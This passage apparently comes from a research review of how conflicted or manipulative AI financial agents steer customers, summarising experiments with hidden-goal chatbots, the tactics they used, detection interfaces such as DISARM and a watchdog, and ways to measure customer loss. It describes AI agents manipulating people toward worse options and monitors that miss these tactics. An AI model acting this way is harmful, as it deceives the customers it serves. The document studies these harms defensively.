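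The latest version of the study puts the financial effect, relative to the neutral agent, at an odds ratio of 5.24 for the manipulative agent and 7.96 for the agent with the list of tactics. An earlier version gives a fuller breakdown, treating a participant's highest-rated option as their choice:

| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with tactics |
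|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Stayed with the best option | 16.7% | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| Stayed with a harmful option | 23.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% |

The first two figures in the top row match the detailed results of that earlier version, and with them each column adds up to 100%. That version's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% instead. The top row also includes people who moved from one harmful option to another.

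Among people who talked to the neutral agent, about 48% of choices after the conversation favoured the best option, compared with 15% and 16% among those who talked to the two manipulative agents. All three groups talked to an agent, so conversation alone can't explain the difference, though it might in Google DeepMind's study.

The gap still combines the harm from the manipulative agent pushing bad options with the loss of the neutral agent's active help in finding the best one. Without a group that had no agent, the size of each effect is unknown. A customer whose bank replaces an honest agent with a conflicted one suffers both effects, while a customer who would otherwise have decided alone is harmed only by the push toward bad options.

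The list of tactics made little difference in the earlier version's breakdown. Participants' ratings moved somewhat further with the tactics, consistent with the higher odds ratio in the latest version, but the differences between the two manipulative agents' ratings were not statistically significant. A hidden goal alone produced most of the effect, as in the investment study.

In the financial conversations, 29.8% of the agent's messages linked the product with pleasant feelings, 23.1% diverted attention from drawbacks and 15.8% presented drawbacks as advantages. Invented facts appeared in 3.9%, urgency in 3.0% and guilt in 2.4%. None of the three most common tactics directly matches any of the eight that Google DeepMind's judge checked for. The judge could therefore find no manipulation when a savings agent says "think of the lower rate as the price of peace of mind".

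The design's main weakness was its low stakes. Participants were choosing for an imaginary shopper and received the same basic payment whatever they chose, so a careless answer did not reduce their pay. Sabour and colleagues call their findings preliminary because the scenarios were hypothetical and low-stakes. The products were also very different from savings or pensions, and each financial group had only 38 to 40 people. Participants with lower self-esteem made more harmful switches, but this was the only significant result among 27 personal and situational factors in the financial analysis, and chance alone would produce about one.

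### A fund that is always worse

An experiment can measure loss much better if one option is worse for everyone. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave participants such a choice and paid them more for better investments.

Each participant decided how much to put into an index fund in every period, then chose between two providers. Both tracked the same invented index. Provider A charged less for each purchase, and provider B took a smaller percentage at the end. The final value of the investment is

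R = (x − β)(1 − α)G

Here x is the amount set aside each period, β the fee per purchase, α the percentage fee at the end and G the growth of the index over all the contributions. Since G is the same for both providers, the better one depends only on the fees and on x. A is better whenever x is below

[β<sub>B</sub>(1 − α<sub>B</sub>) − β<sub>A</sub>(1 − α<sub>A</sub>)] / (α<sub>A</sub> − α<sub>B</sub>)

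Suppose provider A charges $1 per purchase and 10% at the end, while provider B charges $5 and 2%. The formula gives a threshold of $50, and B is better only for contributions above that. A leaves $89.10 of each $100 contribution before growth, and B leaves $93.10. With $30 contributions, A leaves $26.10 of each and B leaves $24.50. Market performance doesn't change which provider is better, so a taste for risk can't justify choosing the worse one.

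*How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (University of Bayreuth, 2026) reports a study in which 3,700 participants chose between a better and a worse provider. Some received no advice, while others used a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini that promoted one of the providers, picked at random. About 64% of those without advice chose the better provider. The share rose to about 87% when the chatbot promoted that provider and fell to about 34% when it promoted the worse one.

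The biased chatbot led roughly 30 in every 100 people to choose a product that was certain to pay them less. This is much stronger evidence of harm than a changed allocation between a cautious and a risky fund. A complete and accurate comparison could never favour the worse provider, so any case the chatbot made for it had to leave something out, mislead or get the sums wrong. The experiment doesn't show which of these the chatbot did, and a small model may sometimes have done them by mistake.

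In the same experiment, the chatbot strongly influenced people's decisions, both for better and for worse. A test that measured only whether people followed its advice would have given the helpful and harmful versions the same score.

In another arm, participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice, and another participant, playing the bank, earned a bonus if they followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot had about as much influence as before. It also had more influence than ordinary people who gave advice on commission, raising the share of correct choices by 9.9 percentage points more than they did when promoting the better provider and lowering it by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. Participants who worked as financial advisers had more influence than the ordinary people but less than the chatbot.

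The effect also depended on how much people invested. Among those who invested small amounts, about 28% chose correctly without advice, and more than 74% did after good advice from the neutrally presented chatbot. Among those who invested larger amounts, more than 87% chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did after misleading advice. The University of Bayreuth notes that those who invested more generally had more financial knowledge, and concludes that biased AI can mislead capable investors.

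Their good record may have a simpler explanation. Provider A was better for small amounts and provider B for large ones, but without advice, about 72% of small investors and 87% of large investors chose B. Many people in both groups may have chosen B for its lower percentage fee, and B happened to be right for large amounts. If so, misleading advice sometimes overturned a lucky rule of thumb rather than careful reasoning. The loss was just as real, but it would be weaker evidence of how well financial knowledge protects people.

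Greubel and colleagues don't have a fully neutral arm either, since even their "neutral" chatbot promoted a provider and was neutral only in how they presented it. Their no-advice group does show what people would have done alone, which neither of the other experiments can show. The share of wrong choices also doesn't measure how much money people would lose. A customer who picks the wrong fund might lose a few pounds or, over a thirty-year pension, a great deal.

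### When influence helps

People hold many financial beliefs that cost them money, and an agent that doesn't correct these beliefs may not serve them well. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) reports three preregistered studies on whether conversations with a model could correct such misconceptions. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −100 to 100.

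In the first study, a persuasive chatbot discussed each person's most strongly held misconception and a strongly held belief that had no right answer. Agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with the other belief, so the chatbot did more than soften people's opinions in general. The change was still there ten days later. On average, people ended up near neutral rather than rejecting the misconception.

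The second study tested whether discussing a misconception with a chatbot lowers people's agreement with it even when the chatbot isn't told to correct it. A chatbot told to correct the misconception lowered agreement by about 49 points more than an unrelated task did. A chatbot that only discussed the misconception had no detectable effect on average, and neither did asking people to write down their own reasons for believing it.

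Worryingly, 27.6% of people moved at least five points further towards their original belief after the discussion without a corrective aim, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task, a difference the average did not show. Ross and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with no corrective aim can make a false belief seem reasonable by taking it seriously. When they asked GPT-4o several times whether it agreed with common misconceptions, its answers to some of them varied between agreement and disagreement.

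Even a neutral chatbot, with no commission and no hidden goal, might strengthen a customer's belief that she should sell whenever the market falls. If researchers compared an agent that has a conflict of interest only with this chatbot, they might conclude that the conflict did little harm, because both groups of customers would do badly.

The third study matched the chatbot's arguments to how much participants said they knew about finance. Arguments at the right level reduced agreement with the misconception by about 54 points, and the reduction was about 29 points smaller when the arguments were pitched too low. Mills worries about this kind of matching in personalised selling, but here it helped people understand why they were wrong, so an evaluator who counted all personalisation as manipulation would also penalise good teaching.

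These studies measured beliefs, and people often don't act on what they know. Participants didn't have to buy or sell anything, so the results can't show how much money the corrections would save.

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) study financial outcomes directly, though only in a simulation. They asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice on saving and investing, and kept 952 of the responses. GPT-5.2 answered these requests for simulated people who followed its advice every year of their adult lives, through pay rises, job losses and changing markets.

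The advice was mostly sound. Almost all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas many of the real respondents had saved little at any age. Nearly everyone invested in shares, mainly through diversified funds, and reduced their exposure after 45. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

The model's advice also had clear faults. It relied on round numbers and rules of thumb, let portfolios drift when markets moved, and called for sharp spending cuts after a job loss even when the person had enough savings to avoid them. A more structured request, with fuller financial details and an explicit reference to the person's best interests, reduced some of these faults but did not fix the drifting portfolios.

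Real customers would follow only some of this advice, so the simulation shows the value of following all of it, not the value of having access to the model. The result still matters for measuring harm. A conflicted agent that leaves a customer's finances unchanged has harmed her if an unconflicted agent would have led her to build up savings and buy a cheap diversified fund, but a before-and-after comparison would show no loss.

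Advice can differ between customers in ways that resemble steering even when there is no conflict of interest. GPT-5.2 recommended that men hold more of their money in shares than women. Choukhmane and colleagues added labels such as "I am a man" to requests that didn't otherwise reveal the writer's sex, and attributed about a third of the gap in diversified share holdings to the label alone. The other two-thirds came from differences in what men and women had written. No sponsor was involved, so a bank whose agent showed the same gap might be passing on a tendency of the underlying model.

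## Whether customers notice the influence

The available experiments suggest that customers often can't tell good influence from bad, so their satisfaction scores, complaints and answers about whether they trust the agent may not reveal manipulation. Banks already collect satisfaction scores and complaints and could easily add a question about trust, which would cost far less than running experiments with a neutral arm.

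### Satisfied with the wrong adviser

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people through a university for *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* and analysed the results of 60. Each participant played an investor described in a short text, such as a cautious one who wanted steady dividends. An adviser running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four stocks. The participant ranked the stocks and rated the adviser out of seven.

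A financial expert had scored how well each stock suited each investor, which gave the researchers a correct ranking to compare with the participant's. They measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones, and 0 on average for random ones.

Twenty-nine participants compared an adviser that used the investor's answers with one that asked the same questions but ignored the answers. The other 31 compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one, both of which used them.

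| Adviser | Match with expert's ranking | "Understands my needs" | Content to rely on it | Willing to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the answers | 0.11 | 5.76 | 5.10 | 5.31 |
| Used the answers | 0.31 | 5.72 | 5.24 | 5.48 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 5.50 | 5.04 | 4.89 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 5.50 | 5.15 | 5.46 |

Participants felt equally well understood by the adviser that used their answers and the one that ignored them. They rated the first significantly higher on only one of seven measures, providing the necessary financial knowledge. When that adviser had correctly understood at most one of the investor's three preferences, the average match fell to −0.23, meaning participants tended to favour the less suitable stocks.

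Takayanagi and colleagues also conclude that people trusted the extroverted adviser more although its advice was worse. Their evidence for this is limited, because they report no significance test for the difference in advice quality, and emotional trust (the "content to rely on it" rating) was significantly higher only among participants whose preferences both advisers had understood. Across the whole group, the clear difference was that people were more willing to use the extroverted adviser. It used more positive language and tended to skip over serious drawbacks, so if a bank let customers choose its agent's personality, they might choose one that mentions fewer risks.

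Neither adviser had anything to sell, and participants judged advice for an imaginary investor. The study therefore shows how poorly people judge the quality of advice, which is a reason to doubt that they would spot manipulation.

### Arguments from the customer's own life

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested whether people think differently of an agent when it becomes more persuasive. They asked 240 people in the US with investing experience to rank three unnamed drug companies, all reasonable investments. Participants then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The model argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned by rotation, but presented it as its own judgement.

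For half the participants, the model tied its arguments to their job, income, household and values. It might tell someone "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". Tailoring the arguments this way made participants more likely to change their ranking (59.2%, up from 35.0%) and moved rankings closer to the model's. Matching the model's tone to the participant's personality had no clear effect.

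The personal arguments made no detectable difference to seven ratings of the model, including trust, likeability and the quality of its answers. Participants rated the model's ranking about 5.4 out of 7 for correctness with or without those arguments, even though the ranking came from a rota.

People who heard personal arguments did, however, recognise the tailoring, and they reported feeling more influenced (5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46). A bank might learn more by asking customers whether the agent affected their decision than by asking whether they liked it. But customers could say yes simply because they know they changed their minds, and those who received excellent advice would also say yes.

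The choices were hypothetical, and since no ranking was wrong, the study can't show a customer loss. The personal arguments also had no detectable effect on how likely participants said they were to invest in each company. The arguments may have mostly affected how participants ranked companies they found about equally appealing.

Opinions can also change when behaviour doesn't. Rahman and colleagues cite a charity experiment by Genç and colleagues in which an agent's personality affected how trustworthy people found it, but not how much they donated. A bank's trust scores could therefore drop even if its agent hasn't changed what customers do.

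### An agent with nothing to gain

Customers may be less suspicious of an agent than of a salesperson because software doesn't want money. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this in five experiments with written scenarios, one of them about banking. In the banking experiment, 299 people read about a bank that paid its executives according to profit. Either an AI or an executive checked that the bank followed its ethical rules. Participants rated the AI's ulterior motives at 3.02 out of 7 and the executive's at 4.36.

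In another experiment, 601 people read about a shoe company, and some learned that the AI or executive in charge of ethics had previously put profit first. This information raised suspicion of the AI from 2.89 to 4.84 and suspicion of the executive from 3.64 to 5.34. People readily suspected the AI once they had a reason, although they still suspected the executive slightly more.

The preference for AI was also weaker in a direct comparison. When 153 people judged whether an AI or a human would enforce a clothing company's labour rules more ethically, the average answer was 46.9 on a scale where 100 fully favoured the AI.

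The AI in these scenarios enforced rules and didn't sell or recommend anything, so the results may not carry over to a savings agent. If they do, customers could be right that the agent itself has no use for a commission and still draw the wrong conclusion, because its operator benefits from one. Pointing this out may not help much, since a similar disclosure made little difference in the University of Bayreuth's experiment.

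### What complaints leave out

None of these experiments tracked complaints, but a complaint requires more from a customer than a rating does, because she has to discover the loss, connect it to the agent and write to the bank. Suppose an agent steers 1,000 savers into an account that costs each of them £140 a year. If one in five notices and one in twenty of those complains, the bank receives ten complaints about £140,000 in annual losses.

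A low number of complaints isn't evidence that customers are being treated well. Complaints could fall because the agent has become better at hiding what it does, and an honest agent that blocks suspicious transfers might attract more complaints than a manipulative one. Complaints are still worth reading, because a single one can lead an investigator to a conversation where manipulation occurred.

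### Warnings from a cartoon dog

If customers can't spot manipulation, another program might do it for them. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built one that reads a conversation, appears on screen as a dog, and barks when it detects a manipulative tactic.

In one study, 150 people in the US, split into five groups of 30, used GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten fixed points, the model had instructions to use a tactic such as flattery, a claim to have human memories or a lopsided comparison of two hotels. The participant then had to make a choice, and could flag any message that seemed suspicious.

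| Help the participant received | Tactics flagged | Model's suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| A briefing on the tactics beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| A briefing and a writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warnings they could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings they had to answer in writing | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Four in five participants flagged nothing. Only the dismissable warnings significantly reduced how often people followed the model, although the difference between these and the warnings that required an answer could be due to chance. Half of the group without help chose a more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable warnings. Yet afterwards, people who had seen the dismissable warnings reported no greater awareness of manipulation than the group without help.

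Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes. The flags are weak evidence for this, because someone who has just watched a dog identify a tactic has little reason to flag it again. The awareness ratings avoid that problem, but groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest change. The model's claims to have human memories provide better evidence. People flagged these claims more than any other tactic (14.0%), but still followed 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them.

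Some of the suggestions were harmless, so following one wasn't always a mistake. The dog also barked wrongly at times. In the group with dismissable warnings, about four of its roughly 13 barks per person were at messages where the researchers had planned no tactic. The results cover only choices that followed a planned tactic, so they can't show whether the warnings also put people off good suggestions. That would matter in finance, where distrust of an honest tool can cost people money.

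No money was at stake in either task. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite two studies that are closer to the case of a sponsored savings account. In a shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, fewer than one in four people noticed that an AI was steering them towards sponsored products, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the effect. Werner and colleagues found that people who correctly identified the steering still often chose the promoted product.

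### Revealing the agent's plan

Smith and colleagues tested a much more detailed form of disclosure with an interface called DISARM. In their experiment, 488 people asked an agent for advice on an everyday topic, such as managing money. The agent had a hidden harmful aim, such as encouraging high-risk financial decisions.

After the agent's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice warning that the agent could be manipulative. Tags then marked each manipulative reply. These participants could click a tag to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve.

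Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the agent's aim without DISARM, and 3.3 points with it. The researchers had designed the agent to steer people towards harm, yet participants without DISARM gave it 5.02 out of 7 for good intentions, compared with 3.51 among those who had it. A bank that relies on trust scores could therefore miss this kind of manipulation.

The interface lowered people's ratings of the agent's good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but lowered their intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. People with DISARM also rarely confronted the agent. They questioned its motives in 4.6% of their messages and offered no resistance in 40.5%.

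Some of the effect on beliefs may come from the study's design. Participants with DISARM had read that the agent was manipulating them before they reported whether their beliefs had changed, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Every participant also talked to a manipulative agent, so the study doesn't show how often such an interface would make people distrust an honest agent.

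DISARM would be hard to use in a bank mainly because it needs access to the agent's plans. Before each reply, the agent chose a tactic and an incentive, and the interface displayed them. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify tactics and incentives from the text alone. Two researchers labelled 100 replies, and their agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between a language model's labels and theirs was 0.01 to 0.11. An outside watchdog would have to work from the text unless the operator revealed the agent's plans, and an operator that wants to manipulate customers has the least reason to reveal them.

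Disclosure can backfire. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest gave the biased advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. DISARM may have done better because it was specific and appeared during the conversation, but nobody has compared it directly with a general notice about commission.

A savings agent could disclose something simpler: "Another account with the same access pays 4.5%. Choosing this one would cost you £140 a year, and we earn a commission on it." The customer could act on this without working out whether anyone was manipulating her. The AI Watchdog results offer this approach some indirect support. When the model favoured one of two named options, people followed it 29.3% of the time, the lowest rate for any tactic, perhaps because they could compare the two themselves.

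## Evidence from services already in use

Most of the financial assistants that AI companies released in 2026 can read a customer's accounts but can't move money. They could still recommend the wrong savings account, and people outside these companies have few ways to check whether they do.

### What agents could do by late 2026

OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to bank accounts in May 2026, in a preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan. Quartz (2026) reports that the connection runs through Plaid, a company that links apps to financial accounts, and reaches more than 12,000 institutions. ChatGPT can analyse balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it can't act on them.

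*Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a similar service that Anthropic was rolling out in early November. The beta, for paying US subscribers, analyses up to two years of transactions and flags unusual charges, and it can't move or invest money either. Anthropic promises not to train its models on financial conversations, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026). This matters for manipulation as well as privacy, because a model that isn't trained on these conversations can't learn from them which phrases persuade worried savers.

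Some services let agents act for customers. In August, the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which can set up savings plans and place trades. Customers had to approve the trades, and the assistants couldn't make payments or withdraw money, according to Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*. Robinhood and Public go further by letting a customer's own agent trade on preset criteria. Shopping agents are getting similar powers. Bonk (2026), in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*, reported on 13 November that a new Wallet feature will let ChatGPT's agents make purchases for their users.

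The largest US banks, by contrast, are restricting agents they don't control. In one week in October, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said that outside agents can't move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched in September, dozens of times a week. The banks still let authorised connections read balances, and Bank of America is working on liability rules with agent developers. Meta and the company Sierra are developing a standard called Poppy, which would let a personal agent identify itself to a bank and show that it has the customer's permission. Customers couldn't use the standard to check whose interests the agent serves.

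Two of these banks are also introducing their own products: JPMorgan is building a cash sweep called Smart Cash, and Schwab is rolling out a product called Charley. A sweep automatically moves spare cash between accounts, which is roughly what the savings agent in the earlier examples does.

A bank has an incentive to limit any savings agent it builds, because a very good one would cost it money. Customers keep about $1.6 trillion at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo without earning any interest on it, according to a *Financial Times* figure in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). Each percentage point of interest on that sum would cost the three banks $16 billion a year. None of these reports suggests that a bank has weakened its agent for this reason, but a customer who can't use an outside agent on her account has to rely more on the bank's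 own.

### What people ask AI about money

Bank accounts and trading platforms are the newest part of this market, but people were already asking chatbots about money. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, August 2026) provides the best evidence on what they asked. It analyses about 1.5 million messages that 6,304 people in the US and India sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025. The participants volunteered their chat histories and were paid for them.

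Bilal and colleagues split long chats into conversations on a single topic, then trained a classifier to find the ones about finance. About 5% of US conversations and 6% of Indian ones concerned financial services, and half of the US users had at least one such conversation. A second classifier sorted these conversations by the user's purpose, and each purpose belonged to one of three levels of delegation.

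| What the user wanted from the AI | Example | US | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform: give facts or explanations | What is the early repayment charge on my mortgage? | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Shape: analyse or advise | Should I refinance? | 58.6% | 49.7% |
| Act: carry something out | Auto-invest monthly | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one conversation can have several purposes. The bottom row represents only about 45 conversations in the US and about a dozen in India. Almost nobody told the AI to choose a product and complete the transaction.

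People had little reason to ask an AI to act for them, because ChatGPT couldn't connect to a bank account until seven months after the data end. The 0.3% therefore reflects what products could do in 2025 as much as people's willingness to delegate. The classifier may also have missed some requests. Real examples of people asking an AI to act were so rare that between 82% and 96% of the training examples for these purposes were synthetic, and real people may phrase such requests differently. Across all purposes, the classifier scored 0.71 on a measure where 1 means it found every case and raised no false alarms.

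The "shape" figure also needs qualifying, because its largest component in the US was solving problems such as a double charge or a suspicious transaction, while steering matters most when someone is choosing a product. Comparisons of products or strategies appeared in 16.9% of US conversations about financial services, and requests for the best option in 14.4%. Still, about 23% of all the US users asked for a comparison at least once in three months.

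Bilal and colleagues conclude that AI already influences financial judgement on a large scale, but their data show only that many people ask it for advice. The histories contain messages and timestamps, but not what anyone bought afterwards or what better options were available. The sample was also young. In India, 89% of participants were under 35 and 77% were men.

Still, Bilal and colleagues have a good point in urging regulators to look at how far AI shapes decisions, not only whether it executes them. The biased chatbot in the University of Bayreuth's experiment never handled anyone's money, but it led many people to the worse provider.

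### What people say they would use

In the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, carried out for the Mills review, the research firm Yonder asked people about services that mostly don't exist yet. Yonder ran an online survey in April 2026 of 5,026 UK adults with an everyday bank account, using quotas for age, income-related characteristics such as housing tenure, and confidence with the internet.

Each person read about one of five financial tasks, in three versions that gave the AI more and more freedom. The overall result, that one in five would use an AI that acts alone on preset goals, hides some differences between tasks:

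| Task | AI recommends | AI acts with permission each time | AI acts alone on preset goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |

These figures combine people who would "definitely" and "probably" use the service. Everyone saw the three versions in the same order, which may have encouraged them to give a lower answer each time. The descriptions also left out who would run the AI and how that firm would make money. The 20% therefore doesn't measure how many people would use an agent that earns a commission.

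Among all adults, 26% called general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT a reliable source of financial information or advice, compared with 57% of those who had already used AI for their finances. Using AI might build trust, or people who already trust it might be more likely to use it.

People worried most about misuse of their data (68%), having no protection if something went wrong (67%) and a few large companies gaining too much power over people's finances (65%). Most (63%) were also highly concerned that AI would recommend products that benefit companies rather than them.

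That 63% doesn't measure manipulation, though. Respondents could have given the same answer whether they had dealt with a dishonest agent or only read about one. And a customer whose agent has put her in the 3.8% account might well tell Yonder that AI is reliable, since the experiments on trust found that people often can't tell good advice from bad.

The survey is more useful for identifying who might be exposed. Yonder divided people who use AI at least monthly into those who trust it to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them and those who don't. About 51% of the trusting group would probably use an autonomous financial AI, compared with 21% of the others. The trusting group was also about twice as likely to believe mistakenly that they could complain through a formal route if AI advice went wrong (39% against 18%). The customers who adopt these agents first may therefore be the least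 likely to check what the agents do.

Of people who used AI when looking for a savings account, 75% said they compared its advice with other information, and 22% said they followed its suggestion. Comparing advice this way should limit the damage from a biased recommendation, but people may overstate how careful they are, and a comparison helps only if the other source includes the account that the AI left out.

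### Adverts in the tools that agents call

Surveys can't detect influence that reaches the agent before the customer sees anything. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues looked for it directly in outside services that agents call through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. They contacted 332,130 addresses, of which 101,363 responded with a list of their tools. The researchers then sent test queries to tools that only read information, and used language models to check suspicious results for paid content.

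Signs of advertising appeared in 579 services (0.57%). Of these, 226 returned adverts in response to the test queries, while the rest showed signs only in their descriptions. Owners had inserted the adverts themselves on about half of the 226. Most of the owners' adverts were affiliate links, which earn a commission if someone buys. An affiliate link doesn't necessarily distort the results, because the service might have listed the same product anyway. Sponsored items, which a service adds because someone paid, are more worrying, but the researchers could attribute only 197 of them, on nine services, to the owners.

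The adverts depended on what the user seemed to want. When Pouryousef and colleagues repeated a query, the two sets of adverts were almost identical, with an overlap of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap fell by about 0.4 when they changed the topic, and by about as much when they changed only the purpose of the question, for instance by adding an intention to buy. Each tool's disclosure stayed the same and was usually poor. About 42% of adverts gave none of the five kinds of information the researchers looked for, such as a label or the advertiser's name, and 65% of the links hid their destination.

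A service may lose money by being honest with agents. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which agents chose an item less often when it carried a "Sponsored" label. If the same happens with savings accounts, a comparison tool that labels its paid listings will sell fewer of those accounts than one that doesn't.

None of this evidence is specific to finance. The 0.57% is a share of services rather than of the answers people receive, so one popular service with adverts could influence more customers than hundreds of obscure ones without them. The true share could also be higher, because 159,724 addresses required a login and the researchers couldn't look behind it. Those addresses probably include financial tools that handle personal data. The study followed adverts only as far as the agent, so it can't show whether any customer saw or acted on them.

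### Shoppers who tested human advisers

Human advisers also meet clients in private, so economists studied them by sending in trained shoppers who posed as clients.

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, arranged nearly 300 such visits to advisers in the Boston area. Some shoppers presented a portfolio invested in sectors that had recently done well, some presented one with a large holding of their employer's shares, and others presented one already in diversified, low-fee index funds. Advisers could gain from some of the mistakes in these portfolios, since a client who chases returns trades more and pays more fees. They had less to gain from leaving clients in index funds, even though those portfolios needed little change.

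The advisers generally failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced those that were profitable for the advisers. They encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who arrived with a cheap, diversified portfolio of index funds. The result for these clients is the most informative, because it is hard to explain as an attempt to repair a bad portfolio.

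*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) applied the same method to life insurance salespeople in India. They could recommend term insurance, which pays out only on death, or whole-life insurance, which combines cover with saving and paid them a larger commission. Whole-life insurance was worse for customers whatever their attitude to risk, because they could get the same cover and more savings by buying term insurance and putting the rest of the money in the bank. The shoppers varied the needs they described and which product they said they thought was better.

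The salespeople overwhelmingly recommended the worse product, and they tended to go along with a shopper's belief even when it was wrong. When India's regulator required sellers to disclose their commission on one type of policy, salespeople switched to recommending other high-commission products that the rule didn't cover. A rule that makes a savings agent disclose commissions on accounts but not on bonds could have the same effect.

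These studies show why agents shouldn't be compared with a perfect adviser. An agent that sometimes favours a sponsor could still give better advice than a salesperson on commission. But the results don't provide a single rate for an agent to beat, because they come from particular products and places, and the Boston visits were in 2008. Many customers wouldn't otherwise have seen an adviser, so for them the fair comparison is with deciding alone.

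Mystery shopping is well suited to testing AI agents. One shopper could ask a bank's agent where to put £20,000 and describe needs that make the sponsored account her best choice, while another describes needs that make it a poor choice. If the agent recommends the account equally often to both, its advice isn't based on their needs. Software also makes it easy to repeat each conversation hundreds of times with the same wording.

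Some parts would be harder than in Boston. An agent that reads transactions would need a real account with a believable history, which a shopper can't act out in a meeting. Automating the visits would mean sending an outside agent into a bank's systems, which the big US banks now block. A shopper also records only the advice, so researchers would need a separate experiment to find out how many real customers follow it.

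### Why there are so few known cases

None of the studies and news reports cited here describes a complaint, enforcement case or published audit establishing that a financial agent manipulated its customer. The closest is the second-hand criticism of finance apps that promoted loans to people with low balances. The lack of such findings is weak evidence that manipulation is rare, because none of these sources is based on a systematic search of regulators' files or ombudsmen's decisions.

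The incidents that have made the news involve access and theft rather than manipulation. CBS News describes customers who broke their bank's terms of service by giving their passwords to agents the bank hadn't vetted. Hong mentions a Cloud Security Alliance note on a cybercrime campaign in which three AI agents allegedly helped to steal more than 600,000 card records. A bank can detect problems like these in its own systems, but it has no similar way to detect when a customer accepts a poor recommendation.

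Pouryousef and colleagues cite the only audit of adverts in a deployed chatbot that they know of. It studied ChatGPT, a general chatbot, and found that adverts appeared below the answer and separate from its text. This supports OpenAI's description of where it puts adverts, but doesn't show whether advertisers influence the answer itself.

In the UK, a person who acts on investment advice from a general-purpose tool has no formal route to redress, so any resulting loss won't appear in official complaint figures. Only 40% of adults in the FCA survey knew that no such route exists.

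Outsiders have trouble seeing the rest because different parties hold the relevant records, and most have a reason to keep them private. Customers hold the records of their own conversations, and Bilal and colleagues had to pay thousands of customers for copies. The operator holds the standing instructions and may fear that publishing them would help competitors or attackers. Commission contracts are private agreements between firms. Logs of an agent's searches and actions are full of personal financial data, so a bank that refuses to share them may be protecting its customers as well as itself.

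A comparison website is easier to check than an agent, because anyone can open the page and see which account comes first. An agent may give each customer a different answer, and those answers aren't public.

Suppose 1,000 savers gave a researcher their conversations with a bank's agent, and the agent had recommended the 3.8% account to 600 of them. She could calculate from that day's rates that each of the 600 stood to lose up to £140 a year. But she couldn't tell whether the agent had an instruction to favour the account, had searched only a partner's list or had failed to load the better rate. The bank could probably find out from its records, as could a regulator with the power to demand them.

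## What to measure, and what the law treats as harm

To find out how much of those savers' loss the conflict of interest caused, a researcher needs a neutral arm and an exact definition of loss. For a single customer,

customer loss = value of the best available suitable option − value of the option taken

An option is suitable if it meets the customer's own conditions, such as getting her money back within a year. A second formula compares two groups of customers:

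manipulation-related loss = average loss with the conflicted agent − average loss with the neutral agent

### What £25.20 measures

A hypothetical trial randomly assigns savers with £20,000 to either a neutral or a conflicted version of an agent. In the neutral arm, 12% take the account that costs them £140 a year, compared with 30% in the conflicted arm. Everyone else takes the best account. The average loss is £16.80 a year in the neutral arm (0.12 × £140) and £42 in the conflicted arm (0.30 × £140), so the extra loss is £25.20 per customer. For a bank with 100,000 such customers, that comes to £2.52 million a year.

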